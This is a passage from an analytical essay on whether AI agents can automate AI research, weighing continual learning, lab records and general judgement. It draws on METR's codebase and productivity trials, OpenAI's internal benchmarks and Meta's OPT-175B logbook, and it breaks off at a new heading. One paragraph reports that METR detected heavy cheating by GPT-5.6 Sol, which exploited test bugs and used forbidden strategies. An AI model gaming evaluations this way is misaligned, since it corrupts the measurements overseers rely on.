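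People would also still do much of the learning. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that current methods rely on humans to feed a model packaged data. A system that learned as people do would collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. When a lab's engineers choose which of last quarter's mistakes to put in the training set, they have already worked out what there is to learn from them.

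Amodei also answers Patel's December 2025 point about labs training models to browse the web and use spreadsheets. He says this training is meant to produce general ability, not to cover every skill. He compares it with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of fiction, and it did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, generalized much better. If training on a wide range of research tasks has the same effect, a new model could start out with better judgement as well as newer facts.

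This would help most with knowledge that changes slowly, such as a codebase's conventions or the usual causes of its failures. A model would still be slow to respond to a correction. A new colleague who hears on Tuesday that a benchmark is unreliable will avoid it on Wednesday, but a frozen model will depend on somebody's note until the next training run adds the warning to its weights.

### Searching over known ideas

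Patel's argument, in an essay of November 2026, depends less on good records. He starts with mathematics, where models went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. He attributes this to the models' great persistence and unusual ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that these systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that they solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

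He thinks the limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, and inventing group theory mattered more than settling any single conjecture. AI labs mainly want a training recipe that works better, even if no one can explain why. A long list of small, measurable improvements could therefore be worth a lot of money to a lab, though it would be of limited interest to a mathematician.

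Patel's main historical example is the transformer. Many earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow and let information from the first words fade. A mechanism called attention lets a network draw directly on any word in the text, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Patel says many researchers had seen before the 2017 transformer paper that attention could help with parallel training and long sequences. The transformer relied on attention and dropped word-by-word reading. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has a half-finished blog post on how someone could have invented it two years earlier.

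If Douglas is right, a program that kept combining published ideas and scoring each combination on translation might have found the transformer sooner, with no knowledge of any particular lab. But the right ideas to combine are much easier to pick out afterwards. The design also used residual connections and layer normalization, two techniques for keeping deep networks trainable, which researchers published in December 2015 and July 2016. Older techniques did similar jobs, so these dates do not refute Douglas, but two years seems like an overestimate. The idea also had to work in practice, and Gomez and Kaiser's codebase helped with that.

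A trial in AI research takes much more compute than checking a proof. Hugging Face's standard trial uses about 288 GPU hours. If one idea in 200 works, a program that tries ideas at random will need 200 trials on average to find one. That is 57,600 GPU hours, about a fifth of the main training run for SmolLM3. A researcher with enough experience to pick ideas of which one in 20 works would need 5,760. A rich lab may be willing to pay for the extra trials when they are small, but it could not if each one were a full training run.

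Trials are also noisy. If one useless idea in 20 looks good by luck, the 200 trials will produce about ten false successes along with the real one. Repeating the promising trials would remove most of these with little extra work. But if an idea helps small models and harms large ones, repeating its trial on small models won't reveal the harm.

Amodei made a similar argument from numbers in 2025, when he asked Kantrowitz to imagine a Nobel-winning biologist who could no longer absorb new information. One such person would be limited, but 10 million of them would still make many breakthroughs. In AI research, though, 10 million copies of a model would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and they would probably have the same blind spots.

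A search also needs a score worth improving. Cindy Wu, responding to Patel on X, wrote that defining such a score so that a model cannot game it is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered that researchers already have good ones. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, they can measure its error on text kept out of the training data. Other tests could measure how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that real advances tend to show up on many measures. The transformer, built for translation, also proved good at predicting other text and generating images.

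Patel also defended his claim that AI can automate work on training data. With Jerry Han, a Princeton student, he compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in another field, so an automated researcher might be able to do it too.

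These replies are strongest for pre-training, where the score is easy to obtain and closely tied to the goal. They are weaker for decisions like the choice of SmolLM3's learning rate, where the team did not think the value that scored best in a short trial was safe for a month-long run. Lambert (2026) makes a similar distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, which would make good ideas more valuable than good execution.

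### Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 discussion, Patel (2026) asked three AI researchers to suppose that 2036 arrives without superintelligence and to name the most likely technical reason. The three were John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models; and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten. Their answers explain an imagined failure and are not forecasts.

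Millidge described a scenario in which models never learn to generalize well and nobody solves continual learning. The models excel at anything people turn into a benchmark or a training exercise but remain disappointing in real use. He thought this scenario unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization.

Schulman agreed with Millidge but put more weight on judgement. He said work gets held up wherever a model has worse judgement than a person or cannot check itself well enough. He added that a new model amazes people at first but starts to seem dumb after a month or so, and he could not say how many times this cycle would repeat. He also pointed out that people do not become 100 times more productive by using a model that writes far more code than a person can.

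O'Neill was more concerned with the learning method itself. He thought the outcome depends on how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning falls short of the best learner a chip could run. Many people assume instead that once an agent is even 0.1 percent better than every human at AI research, labs can run hundreds of thousands of copies and overcome every other obstacle.

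Only Millidge named continual learning as part of the problem, and he also named a failure to generalize. The weaknesses Schulman described are not gaps in local knowledge. A lab could give its model every record it has and still need people to catch errors the model misses in its own work.

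## The case that the missing skill is general judgement

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI agents lack the judgement for open-ended research. They do not discuss lab records, but their argument implies that both Patel and Amodei have misidentified what agents lack. A model could know everything about a lab and still misjudge what counts as a result. Suppose an agent has read all of Hugging Face's logs and compares the two learning-rate schedules at a single peak rate. It finds no difference and concludes that the choice of schedule never matters. The agent made this mistake because it treated one peak rate as enough evidence, not because it was missing any fact about Hugging Face.

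### Research without a score

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify. An agent can improve a score by hill-climbing, which means making a change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an agent cannot use hill-climbing to decide which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to abandon an approach and start over. Researchers have to make these decisions before they have a score to improve.

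Poor decisions of this kind can waste good ideas. If a quick test detects a real improvement only 30 percent of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard seven good ideas in ten, however well it writes the code. A careful researcher would notice that the test was too weak to count against the idea.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the resulting work. Some members of the Kirgis team blame poor judgement or a lack of creativity, while others blame "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents clung to early conclusions. These problems might need different remedies. Starting a new session without the earlier reasoning could help an agent that is stuck on an early conclusion, but not one that cannot recognize strong evidence.

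Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to bring rapid gains in efficiency, which is easy to measure, but not explosive progress. Like Amodei, they cite Amdahl's law, because the work that agents cannot speed up would limit the overall pace. How much this limits a lab depends on how much of its progress comes from open-ended work, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Patel thinks a long series of measurable improvements could take AI very far. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results.

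### Lambert on engineering and ideas

Lambert rejects Patel's claim about continual learning but still doubts that models will soon replace top researchers. In his October 2026 essay, he says many of those researchers expect AI to outdo them within a few years, and he thinks this is because they are watching models get much better at engineering and infrastructure. He agrees that this progress will make experiments far easier, but does not expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

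Much of the engineering can be measured clearly, for example by how many tokens a chip processes per second in training or how much each answer costs. Companies have often cut the cost of running a model by 10 to 30 percent after setting its price, and Lambert expects agents to capture most of the easy savings within a few years. Before deep learning, he says, AI depended more on research than on engineering. Today the best researchers are known for making their ideas work at scale in complicated systems. As agents take over that work, he expects good ideas to be the scarce part of research.

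Lambert also thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pre-training research within two or three years, at least for choosing architectures and data for the current kind of model. This concedes a large part of Patel's case. The ideas Lambert expects to stay scarce are mainly those that would lead to a new kind of AI. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he gives continual learning itself as an example of something hill-climbing may not find.

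Lambert's reason is that the best researchers have to balance many measures at once and make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text better is not always more useful to people. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, software that searches automatically for good model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. AutoML is a weak precedent because those systems could not read papers or write code.

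Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, accepts that designing and testing experiments may soon be ten times faster, but does not expect the same speedup in generating hypotheses or building intuition. He says much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and setting standards, and that people's understanding will improve only slightly. Such limited improvement would slow a lab as long as people direct its research, but would matter less if models could choose good experiments without anyone understanding why they were good.

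Lambert's view is also in some tension with that of Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers whose questions they used thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong later, when testing those hypotheses and responding to the results.

A larger study suggests that models are weak at the stage between having an idea and testing it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models with the work of human researchers in four fields. The models reached about 26 percent of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cite, and 18 percent at matching their ideas. They often chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. That difference alone doesn't make the models' ideas worse, but in blind reviews by experts, the AI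 proposals fell furthest behind on expected success, and those with ideas found in no human paper did worst.

### What eight researchers expected in 2024

Even before today's agents existed, some people expected engineering to be automated before judgement. David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). Four had helped to develop large language models at leading labs or in major open-source projects. The work the interviewees described fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen counted coding and debugging as part of designing experiments.

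Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, though this seemed to take them little time. Engineering took much more. One participant estimated that debugging takes about 70 percent of coding time, if debugging includes everything after the code first fails. Owen combined the participants' answers into a rating for each part of the work.

| Part of the work | Expected difficulty for AI | Reason |
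|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Planning experiments in detail | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Writing a first version of the code | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
| Making code faster or able to run at scale | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easy to check, and even simple ones save time |
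| Organizing training on many machines | Unclear | Training data leaves out many details |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive |
| Analysing results | Harder | Needs reliable reasoning about unfamiliar situations |

Some of these reasons concern missing information rather than judgement. One participant said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a research paper would rarely mention. Another had to work out how chips were designed to write faster code for them. A model might do better at both if someone gave it this information.

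All eight expected AI to automate implementation first, but they disagreed about how far that automation would get in five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks, and two expected little effect on research.

They were right about the order, and the two optimists were closest on what agents would be able to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026. The pessimists were more accurate about how much AI assistance would raise productivity. One had called a gain of 20 to 50 percent optimistic, and Amodei's February 2026 estimate for Anthropic was at most 20 percent. The later METR finding that Patel cites suggests the gain has since grown.

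One participant expected it would be hard to automate open-ended work such as raising a model's score from 75 to 80 percent by any means available, but that expectation has fared badly. PostTrainBench now sets a similar task, giving agents a fixed time to improve small open models through further training. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, reports that the best score rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 23.2 percent in March 2026 and 44.7 percent in August. A better scaffold accounts for some of the rise, since the model behind the August record scored 34.1 percent without it.

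Agents therefore do not need to be told which method to use, as long as they can measure success. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on verification, but it also narrows the range of work that, by their argument, still needs people. Lambert had warned in March that progress on this benchmark would soon become misleading. He thinks over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

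One interview participant raised another concern, which is harder to check. They thought that researchers doing something new should write the code themselves, because making each decision helps them understand the results and debug them later. If that is right, a lab that hands its coding to agents may gradually weaken the human judgement it still depends on.

### Whether judgement has to be learned on the job

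A defender of Patel's view can reply that judgement is learned on the job too. Researchers choose projects, find out months later which ones failed, and choose better next time. Anthropic describes a similar progression among its staff, in which new employees might fix a broken button, more experienced ones investigate why a network slows down, and the most senior decide what a team should build next quarter. If people can learn to make those decisions only by seeing their own projects through, weak judgement is just one result of being unable to learn on the job.

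The reply is plausible about people, but a model does not have to acquire judgement in the same way, because during training it can learn from the successes and failures of thousands of projects run by other people. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gives some evidence that this works. Models with 8 billion weights were trained to predict which of two ideas would do better in experiments. They outperformed much larger frontier models, and some of the skill carried over to other fields. However, choosing between two finished ideas is easier than inventing a good one or knowing when to give up.

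*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes other work that used signals from the research community, such as how quickly papers gather citations, as signs of good taste. A model could learn from these signals what a whole field tends to reward, but not which ideas suit one lab's data and machines.

Giving a model more to read may not be enough. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed inexpensive experiments and forecast their results. The forecasts beat a simple base rate, but the agents' reading and searching did not make them measurably better than forecasts from the same model acting as a judge. This counts against the idea that context can supply judgement, although the agents were not reading one lab's private records or learning from months of their own results.

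Some judgement should transfer between labs, such as knowing that a single run proves little. But a sense of which small trials predict the results of one lab's largest runs may not transfer, and the researchers who have it may be unable to explain it.

One way to tell them apart would be to have researchers predict the results of past experiments they had not seen. Suppose, with invented figures, that veterans of a lab pick the better of two experiments 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. An equally experienced visitor from another lab scores 60 percent, which rises to 73 after reading the host lab's records. Of the veterans' 25-point advantage over guessing, 10 points would come from transferable judgement and 13 from the records, while the last 2 might require time in the lab. If a frozen model with the same records scored only 60, most of its shortfall would be in general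 skill or judgement.

A second test could show whether a model needs feedback from its own projects. Developers could train two models on results from many other labs, and also update one model's weights on results from the host lab. If both predicted the host lab's new experiments equally well, learning on the job would have added nothing to this kind of judgement. If only the updated model matched the veterans, even after both models had read the lab's records, Patel's view would gain support. Predicting which experiment will work best is only part of judgement, so the same people and models should also predict which findings would hold up in a larger repeat.

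### Where the three views differ

The three views differ most clearly on how a skilled newcomer and a model would perform if both had all the lab's records. If research needs learning on the job, both should do much worse than an insider. If good records are enough, both should do almost as well as one. If models lack general judgement, the newcomer should do well but the model should not, and the model should make similar mistakes on public problems that require no local knowledge. A newer model with better judgement should then do better than the old one in every lab at once, even with frozen weights.

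| Task | If research needs learning on the job | If good records are enough | If models lack general judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Agents keep breaking a lab's unusual conventions, even with full documentation | Such mistakes become rare once agents have the code and its history | Agents do well when someone specifies the task, but write sound code for poor experiments |
| Debugging | Insiders find faults much faster than newcomers who have every log | Logs of past failures close most of the gap | Agents fix explicit errors but miss wrong results that produce no error message |
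| Designing experiments | People's designs get worse when they change labs, even if they can read the new lab's records | Access to past experiments brings a model close to the insiders' level | Models design weak tests even for public problems |
| Interpreting results | Models make mistakes that only people with long experience of the lab notice | Notes on past mistakes prevent most new ones | Models accept thin evidence, and skilled outsiders notice |
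| Choosing what to work on | Even experienced newcomers choose poorly until they have seen projects through in the lab | Models choose well once they know the lab's plans and failed ideas, or make up for poor choices by trying more ideas where a good score exists | Models choose poorly even with those records, until better training improves their judgement |

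## Writing and debugging code in a lab's own codebase

In 2025 METR gave a few tasks from its own repository to both maintainers and outsiders. The experiment was tiny, but few others compare insiders with outsiders on the code of an organisation that does AI research.

### Maintainers and contractors at METR

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR took five recent issues (written requests to fix a fault or add a feature) from an internal repository. METR's staff needed to do this work anyway. METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then had outside contractors and three AI models attempt the same issues. The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which are now far out of date, and they had not seen the answers in training.

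Maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would a colleague's pull request (a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main code). Code they could merge as it stood scored 1, and code with only trivial blemishes scored 0.75. Code that needed small but essential corrections scored 0.25, and code that needed fundamental rework scored 0. METR split one issue in two because it described two separate pieces of work, and has contractor times for four of the resulting six issues.

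| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a plotting step crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8: resampled runs lack weights | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 |
| 11: add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

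The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Local knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. Some contractors had to ask about things that a newcomer as skilled as the maintainers would have known, such as DVC (a common tool for tracking data and experiments) or bootstrapping (a standard statistical method).

Contractors also spend time reading the instructions and finding out how to submit an answer. METR watched recordings of 50 contractor attempts and found that this took between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. That is about 11 minutes at most, so it explains little of the gap. Subtracting 11 minutes from the first contractor's 81 minutes leaves 70, which is still 14 times the maintainer's 5. On issue 8 the measured ratio is too low, because the contractor's code still needed work after 113 minutes.

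The gap is large as a ratio but small in hours. On three of the four issues, an outsider took 93 minutes or less to write code that the maintainers would merge. The contractors could evidently find most of what they lacked at the start in the repository or in public documentation. Reading those files takes a person an hour, but a model can do it in seconds.

Issue 8, the exception, consisted of a title and one sentence, which said that METR's hierarchical bootstrapping did not reweight runs. A maintainer would know which weights were meant and why they mattered, while an outsider had to work out both from the code. METR uses this issue to illustrate how much familiarity with a codebase can speed people up.

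The models had different problems from the contractors. According to METR, they knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. The clearest case is issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, yet none of the models completed it in about 30 attempts. The models could open all ten files, so lack of access did not cause the failures.

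METR also tried contractors as graders. Their scores correlated with one another at only 50 to 60 percent, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the maintainers' scores. Contractors took 8 minutes to grade each submission, while maintainers took 3.5. Maintainers were therefore better at judging whether a change was good enough for this codebase, as well as faster at writing one.

### Outsiders as the human baseline

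These results affect the interpretation of METR's best-known measure, a model's time horizon. METR times people on a set of software tasks and then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and β sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique from October, counts 228 tasks behind METR's current plot. It finds that human time is a good guide overall to how hard a task is for AI, apart from a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

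The horizon depends on whose times go into t. If the people setting the times took k times as long on every task, each log t would rise by log k, and the fitted h would be k times as large for the same model. Contractors set most of the times for METR's longer tasks. METR found that the models did about as well on its five internal issues as the contractors' times would predict, but that the maintainers' times predicted the models' performance poorly. A model's horizon therefore corresponds better to the work of someone new to a codebase than to that of someone who knows it.

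At the time, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. Dividing this by the ratios METR measured suggests that o1 would succeed half the time on jobs that take a maintainer between 2 and 7 minutes. It averaged 0.58 on the three five-minute jobs and 0 on the three longer ones. This roughly matches the prediction, but six jobs are too few to confirm much.

By the same arithmetic, a horizon of 16 hours would correspond to between 50 minutes and 3 hours of a maintainer's time. That is probably too low for long jobs, because an hour spent learning how a repository is laid out makes a five-minute fix take 13 times as long but adds only an eighth to a day's work. Long jobs can also touch more unfamiliar code, though, so the gap between newcomers and maintainers may not shrink that much. METR's times also count only the people who succeeded, which makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are and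 understates what the models can do.

By mid-2026, cheating was a further problem for the measure. METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with a model) that METR did not consider the result robust, but judged from other evidence that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Cheating of this kind has little to do with missing local knowledge, and giving the model more of a lab's records would not prevent it.

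### AI tools in the hands of insiders

The contractors' times show how long it takes to acquire local knowledge. A second METR experiment studied developers who already had it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports this experiment, which Patel cited to Amodei. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks averaged two hours each. For each one, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

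The developers had to define each job before the coin flip. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which can rise with AI even if no more work gets done, because a model may write longer code or a developer may split a job into pieces. Becker and colleagues instead estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

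They found that developers took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). At that rate, a developer using AI would finish about 16 percent fewer tasks in a week. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Among outside experts, machine learning researchers predicted a cut of 38 percent and economists 39 percent. People's impressions of their own speed are therefore weak evidence, including those of engineers at AI companies who report no trouble with their models' knowledge of the codebase.

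Local knowledge was likely to matter in this setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, or about 11 million tokens at ten tokens a line, so a model could process only a small part of one at a time. The developers had each made about 1,500 changes to their project and knew what its reviewers would accept. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, AI made developers 56 percent faster at writing a very basic web server from scratch. That task takes no knowledge of an existing codebase, and models were trained on many examples of it.

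Unwritten knowledge of the repositories is therefore a natural explanation for the slowdown, but the trial could not isolate its effect because every participant was an insider. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, including some that raised the developers' own performance and some that limited the AI's, and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that many of these were specific to the setting, and that better prompts, agent software or fine-tuning might have produced a speedup even with the same models.

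Some of the lost time was probably avoidable. One participant later said that, when using AI tools, they often lost time cleaning up the same small breaches of a project's conventions, and thought that written instructions to the model would have prevented many of them. A developer could have written down that local knowledge in a few lines. The same participant also lost time for a reason unrelated to knowledge, admitting to browsing social media while waiting for the model and forgetting to come back.

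### The 2026 update

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR started a second one with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, but reported in February 2026 that the data were too unreliable to give a clear answer (METR 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both intervals include no effect.

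METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to take part. Many refused to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One developer reported leaving out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

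The returning developers are the most informative group about local knowledge. They still knew their projects far better than any model did, and no model had learned those projects on the job in the intervening months. If the developers really went from losing time to saving it, the likely causes are better models, agents that could search a repository on their own, and the developers' own practice with the tools. In that case, the earlier tools' lack of learning on the job was not what had slowed the developers down.

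The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If unwritten history were the main obstacle for AI, AI should have helped these developers more, since young projects have less history. Instead, its estimated benefit was smaller for them. The intervals overlap and the selection problems are severe, so this is only weak evidence against the importance of unwritten history.

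METR is considering a simpler design in which every developer gets the same fixed task, with or without AI. This would also let METR compare insiders and newcomers on the same job, which neither trial allowed.

### Agents in OpenAI's repository

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes Monorepo-Bench, which tests models on the company's own code. An agent receives a copy of a large internal repository from before a real change was made, along with a description of what the change should do. The agent edits the files, and a hidden test checks whether the new code works. By July 2026, OpenAI had dropped the benchmark because the models' scores were approaching the maximum. The models could make most of the changes once someone had described them, even though they had never worked at the company as an employee does.

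That description matters because the people who write the prompts, tests and any hints have already decided that the change is needed, what it should do, and what the agent needs to know. In METR's issue 8, the request left out much of this, and the contractor struggled. Hidden tests also can't show whether the new code follows the team's conventions or duplicates an existing function. METR's maintainers judged such things when they graded by hand.

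In KernelGen 1P, another OpenAI test, an agent writes kernels for chips that OpenAI designed for itself, so there is little public code to learn from. The agent gets reference materials, a development environment, and tests of correctness and speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports strong performance. One of the engineers Owen interviewed in 2024 had needed to work out how chips were designed before writing fast code for them. Documents can evidently supply much of that knowledge in place of familiarity, at least when the agent can immediately measure whether its code has become faster.

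OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra completed 63.9 percent of a set of internal database migrations, compared with 42.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, Astra scored 57.9 percent against Sol's 37.3. It also found the right passages in contexts of 512,000 to a million tokens 96.3 percent of the time, up from 73.8. This weakens Patel's objection that models get worse at using very long contexts, although finding a passage is easier than understanding how a million tokens of code fit together.

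For another coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a written reminder to read the repository's instructions, inspect nearby code and follow established conventions. Agents had ignored such conventions when Karpathy was writing nanochat. The reminder contains no information about the particular repository. Developers still include it, which suggests that a model's default habits remain a problem, but also that general instructions are an easy remedy.

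The local knowledge needed for larger jobs may fit into a prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how a researcher had Sol carry out the later stages of training for another OpenAI model. The instructions covered the training configuration, which chips to use, the scripts that launch a run and the checks to make on it. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. This was a company showcase rather than a controlled test, but most of what Sol needed to know about OpenAI's systems was the kind of thing a new employee would ask in the first week.

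Local knowledge probably accounts for most of an insider's advantage on small code changes. METR's contractors needed over an hour for fixes that took maintainers five minutes, and gaps in their general skill explain only part of that. But an agent can read most of the local knowledge in the repository, as the contractors did. The main things missing from the code are the purpose of a change and the standard that reviewers will apply. Insiders now supply the purpose when they write the request and apply the standard when they review the result. A team could write down more of both, but it is less clear how well a model would follow a long list of the team's preferences, because tests like Monorepo-Bench check only whether the code works.

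### Failures in the OPT-175B logbook

Debugging depends more than writing code does on knowing what happened before, since the cause of a fault may be a change someone made last week or a machine that has failed before. Meta left an unusually full public record of this work. In 2022 Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the company would release the logbook of the model's day-to-day training. The computing engineer Glenn Lockwood writes in *OPT-175B* that the logbook is 114 pages long and documents the on-call engineers who kept the run going between November 2021 and January 2022. He estimates that the system was making progress for only 52 to 59 percent of that time.

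Hardware caused many of the interruptions. The run used 992 chips, and over two months the engineers restarted it by hand at least 35 times, while hardware failures caused an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts. Any competent engineer could replace a failed machine and restart from a saved copy. Knowing the cluster's history helps an engineer decide which machine to suspect, especially if one has caused trouble before but passed its tests each time. An engineer who had been on call all month might remember that history, but a newcomer or a model would need a record of each machine's past failures.

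Other interruptions came from the training itself, when the loss began to climb and did not recover. The warning sign was a steady fall in a number called the loss scale. OPT-175B kept its weights in a 16-bit format, where anything below about 0.00000003 rounds to zero. Gradients, the values used to adjust each weight, are often that small, so the software multiplies the loss by the loss scale before computing the gradients, then divides them by the same number. If the enlarged gradients are too big for the format, the software skips that step and lowers the loss scale. This happens occasionally in a healthy run, but if the loss scale keeps falling towards zero, the gradients are growing out of control.

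Meta's engineers noticed that failing runs showed this pattern along with a jump in the size of the values in the network's final layer. They responded by restarting from a copy saved when the loss scale was still at least 1, using a lower learning rate. They also reduced the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3.

Most of this repair required general skill. A collapsing loss scale means the same thing in any lab, and lowering the learning rate is a standard response. Finding a healthy saved copy requires local information, but the run's own logs contain it. The run's history matters most for deciding how far to lower the rate. If two engineers on earlier shifts had each already halved it, a third who didn't know this might halve it again and slow training for no benefit, when the real cause was a faulty machine. Engineers can pass on such facts in a logbook at the end of a shift, and a model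 could read the same entries.

Knowing when to intervene is harder. According to slides on sam.onl (2026), two other large models of the period, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, also had frequent loss spikes, and only some of GLM's recovered by themselves. Recognizing early which spikes will recover would save a lot of computing time. Because the same problem appeared at several labs, this skill is closer to general judgement than to knowledge of one cluster, and an engineer who had watched spikes elsewhere would probably have been useful to Meta from the first day.

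The slides also show how quickly engineers can turn such work into software. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips, the run failed 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and automation handled 99 percent of the recoveries. That left about four for people to handle, compared with at least 35 manual restarts on a system one sixteenth the size. Engineers had worked out what to do and written it into a program, which did not learn from experience during the run. They can do this when the response to a fault is nearly always the same.

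### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI built a harder debugging test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from 20 problems it had run into in its own projects. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had influenced the outcome of large training runs. The problems include unexplained losses of performance, strange training metrics and subtle bugs. The model works in a container (an isolated copy of a computer system) with the relevant code and the files that the original runs produced. It gets one attempt to find and explain the cause.

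The scores were very low. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex did best of the models it compared, with 8.33 percent, or fewer than two of the 20 problems on average. In April, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a top score of 5.8 percent for a different set of three models. Solving one more problem adds five points, so the lower figure in April does not show a decline.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that models can't use a lab's records to diagnose its hardest faults. OpenAI dropped the test in July after a review found that some of the problems couldn't be solved under test conditions. An expert new to OpenAI would also have failed those problems if given the same container, so a model's failure on them isn't evidence that frozen weights or weak judgement held it back. OpenAI has not said how many problems were unsolvable. Even if half were, the March score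 would be equivalent to only about 17 percent on the rest, which is still poor.

The way OpenAI chose the problems also complicates the comparison with insiders. Each problem took a team at the company more than a day to solve, so full local knowledge, including the history of the code, was evidently not enough to make it easy. The team presumably found the cause by forming hypotheses and testing them, sometimes by running new experiments. A model that has only old files may be unable to get the same evidence, however well it reasons.

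### OpenAI's 41 research bugs

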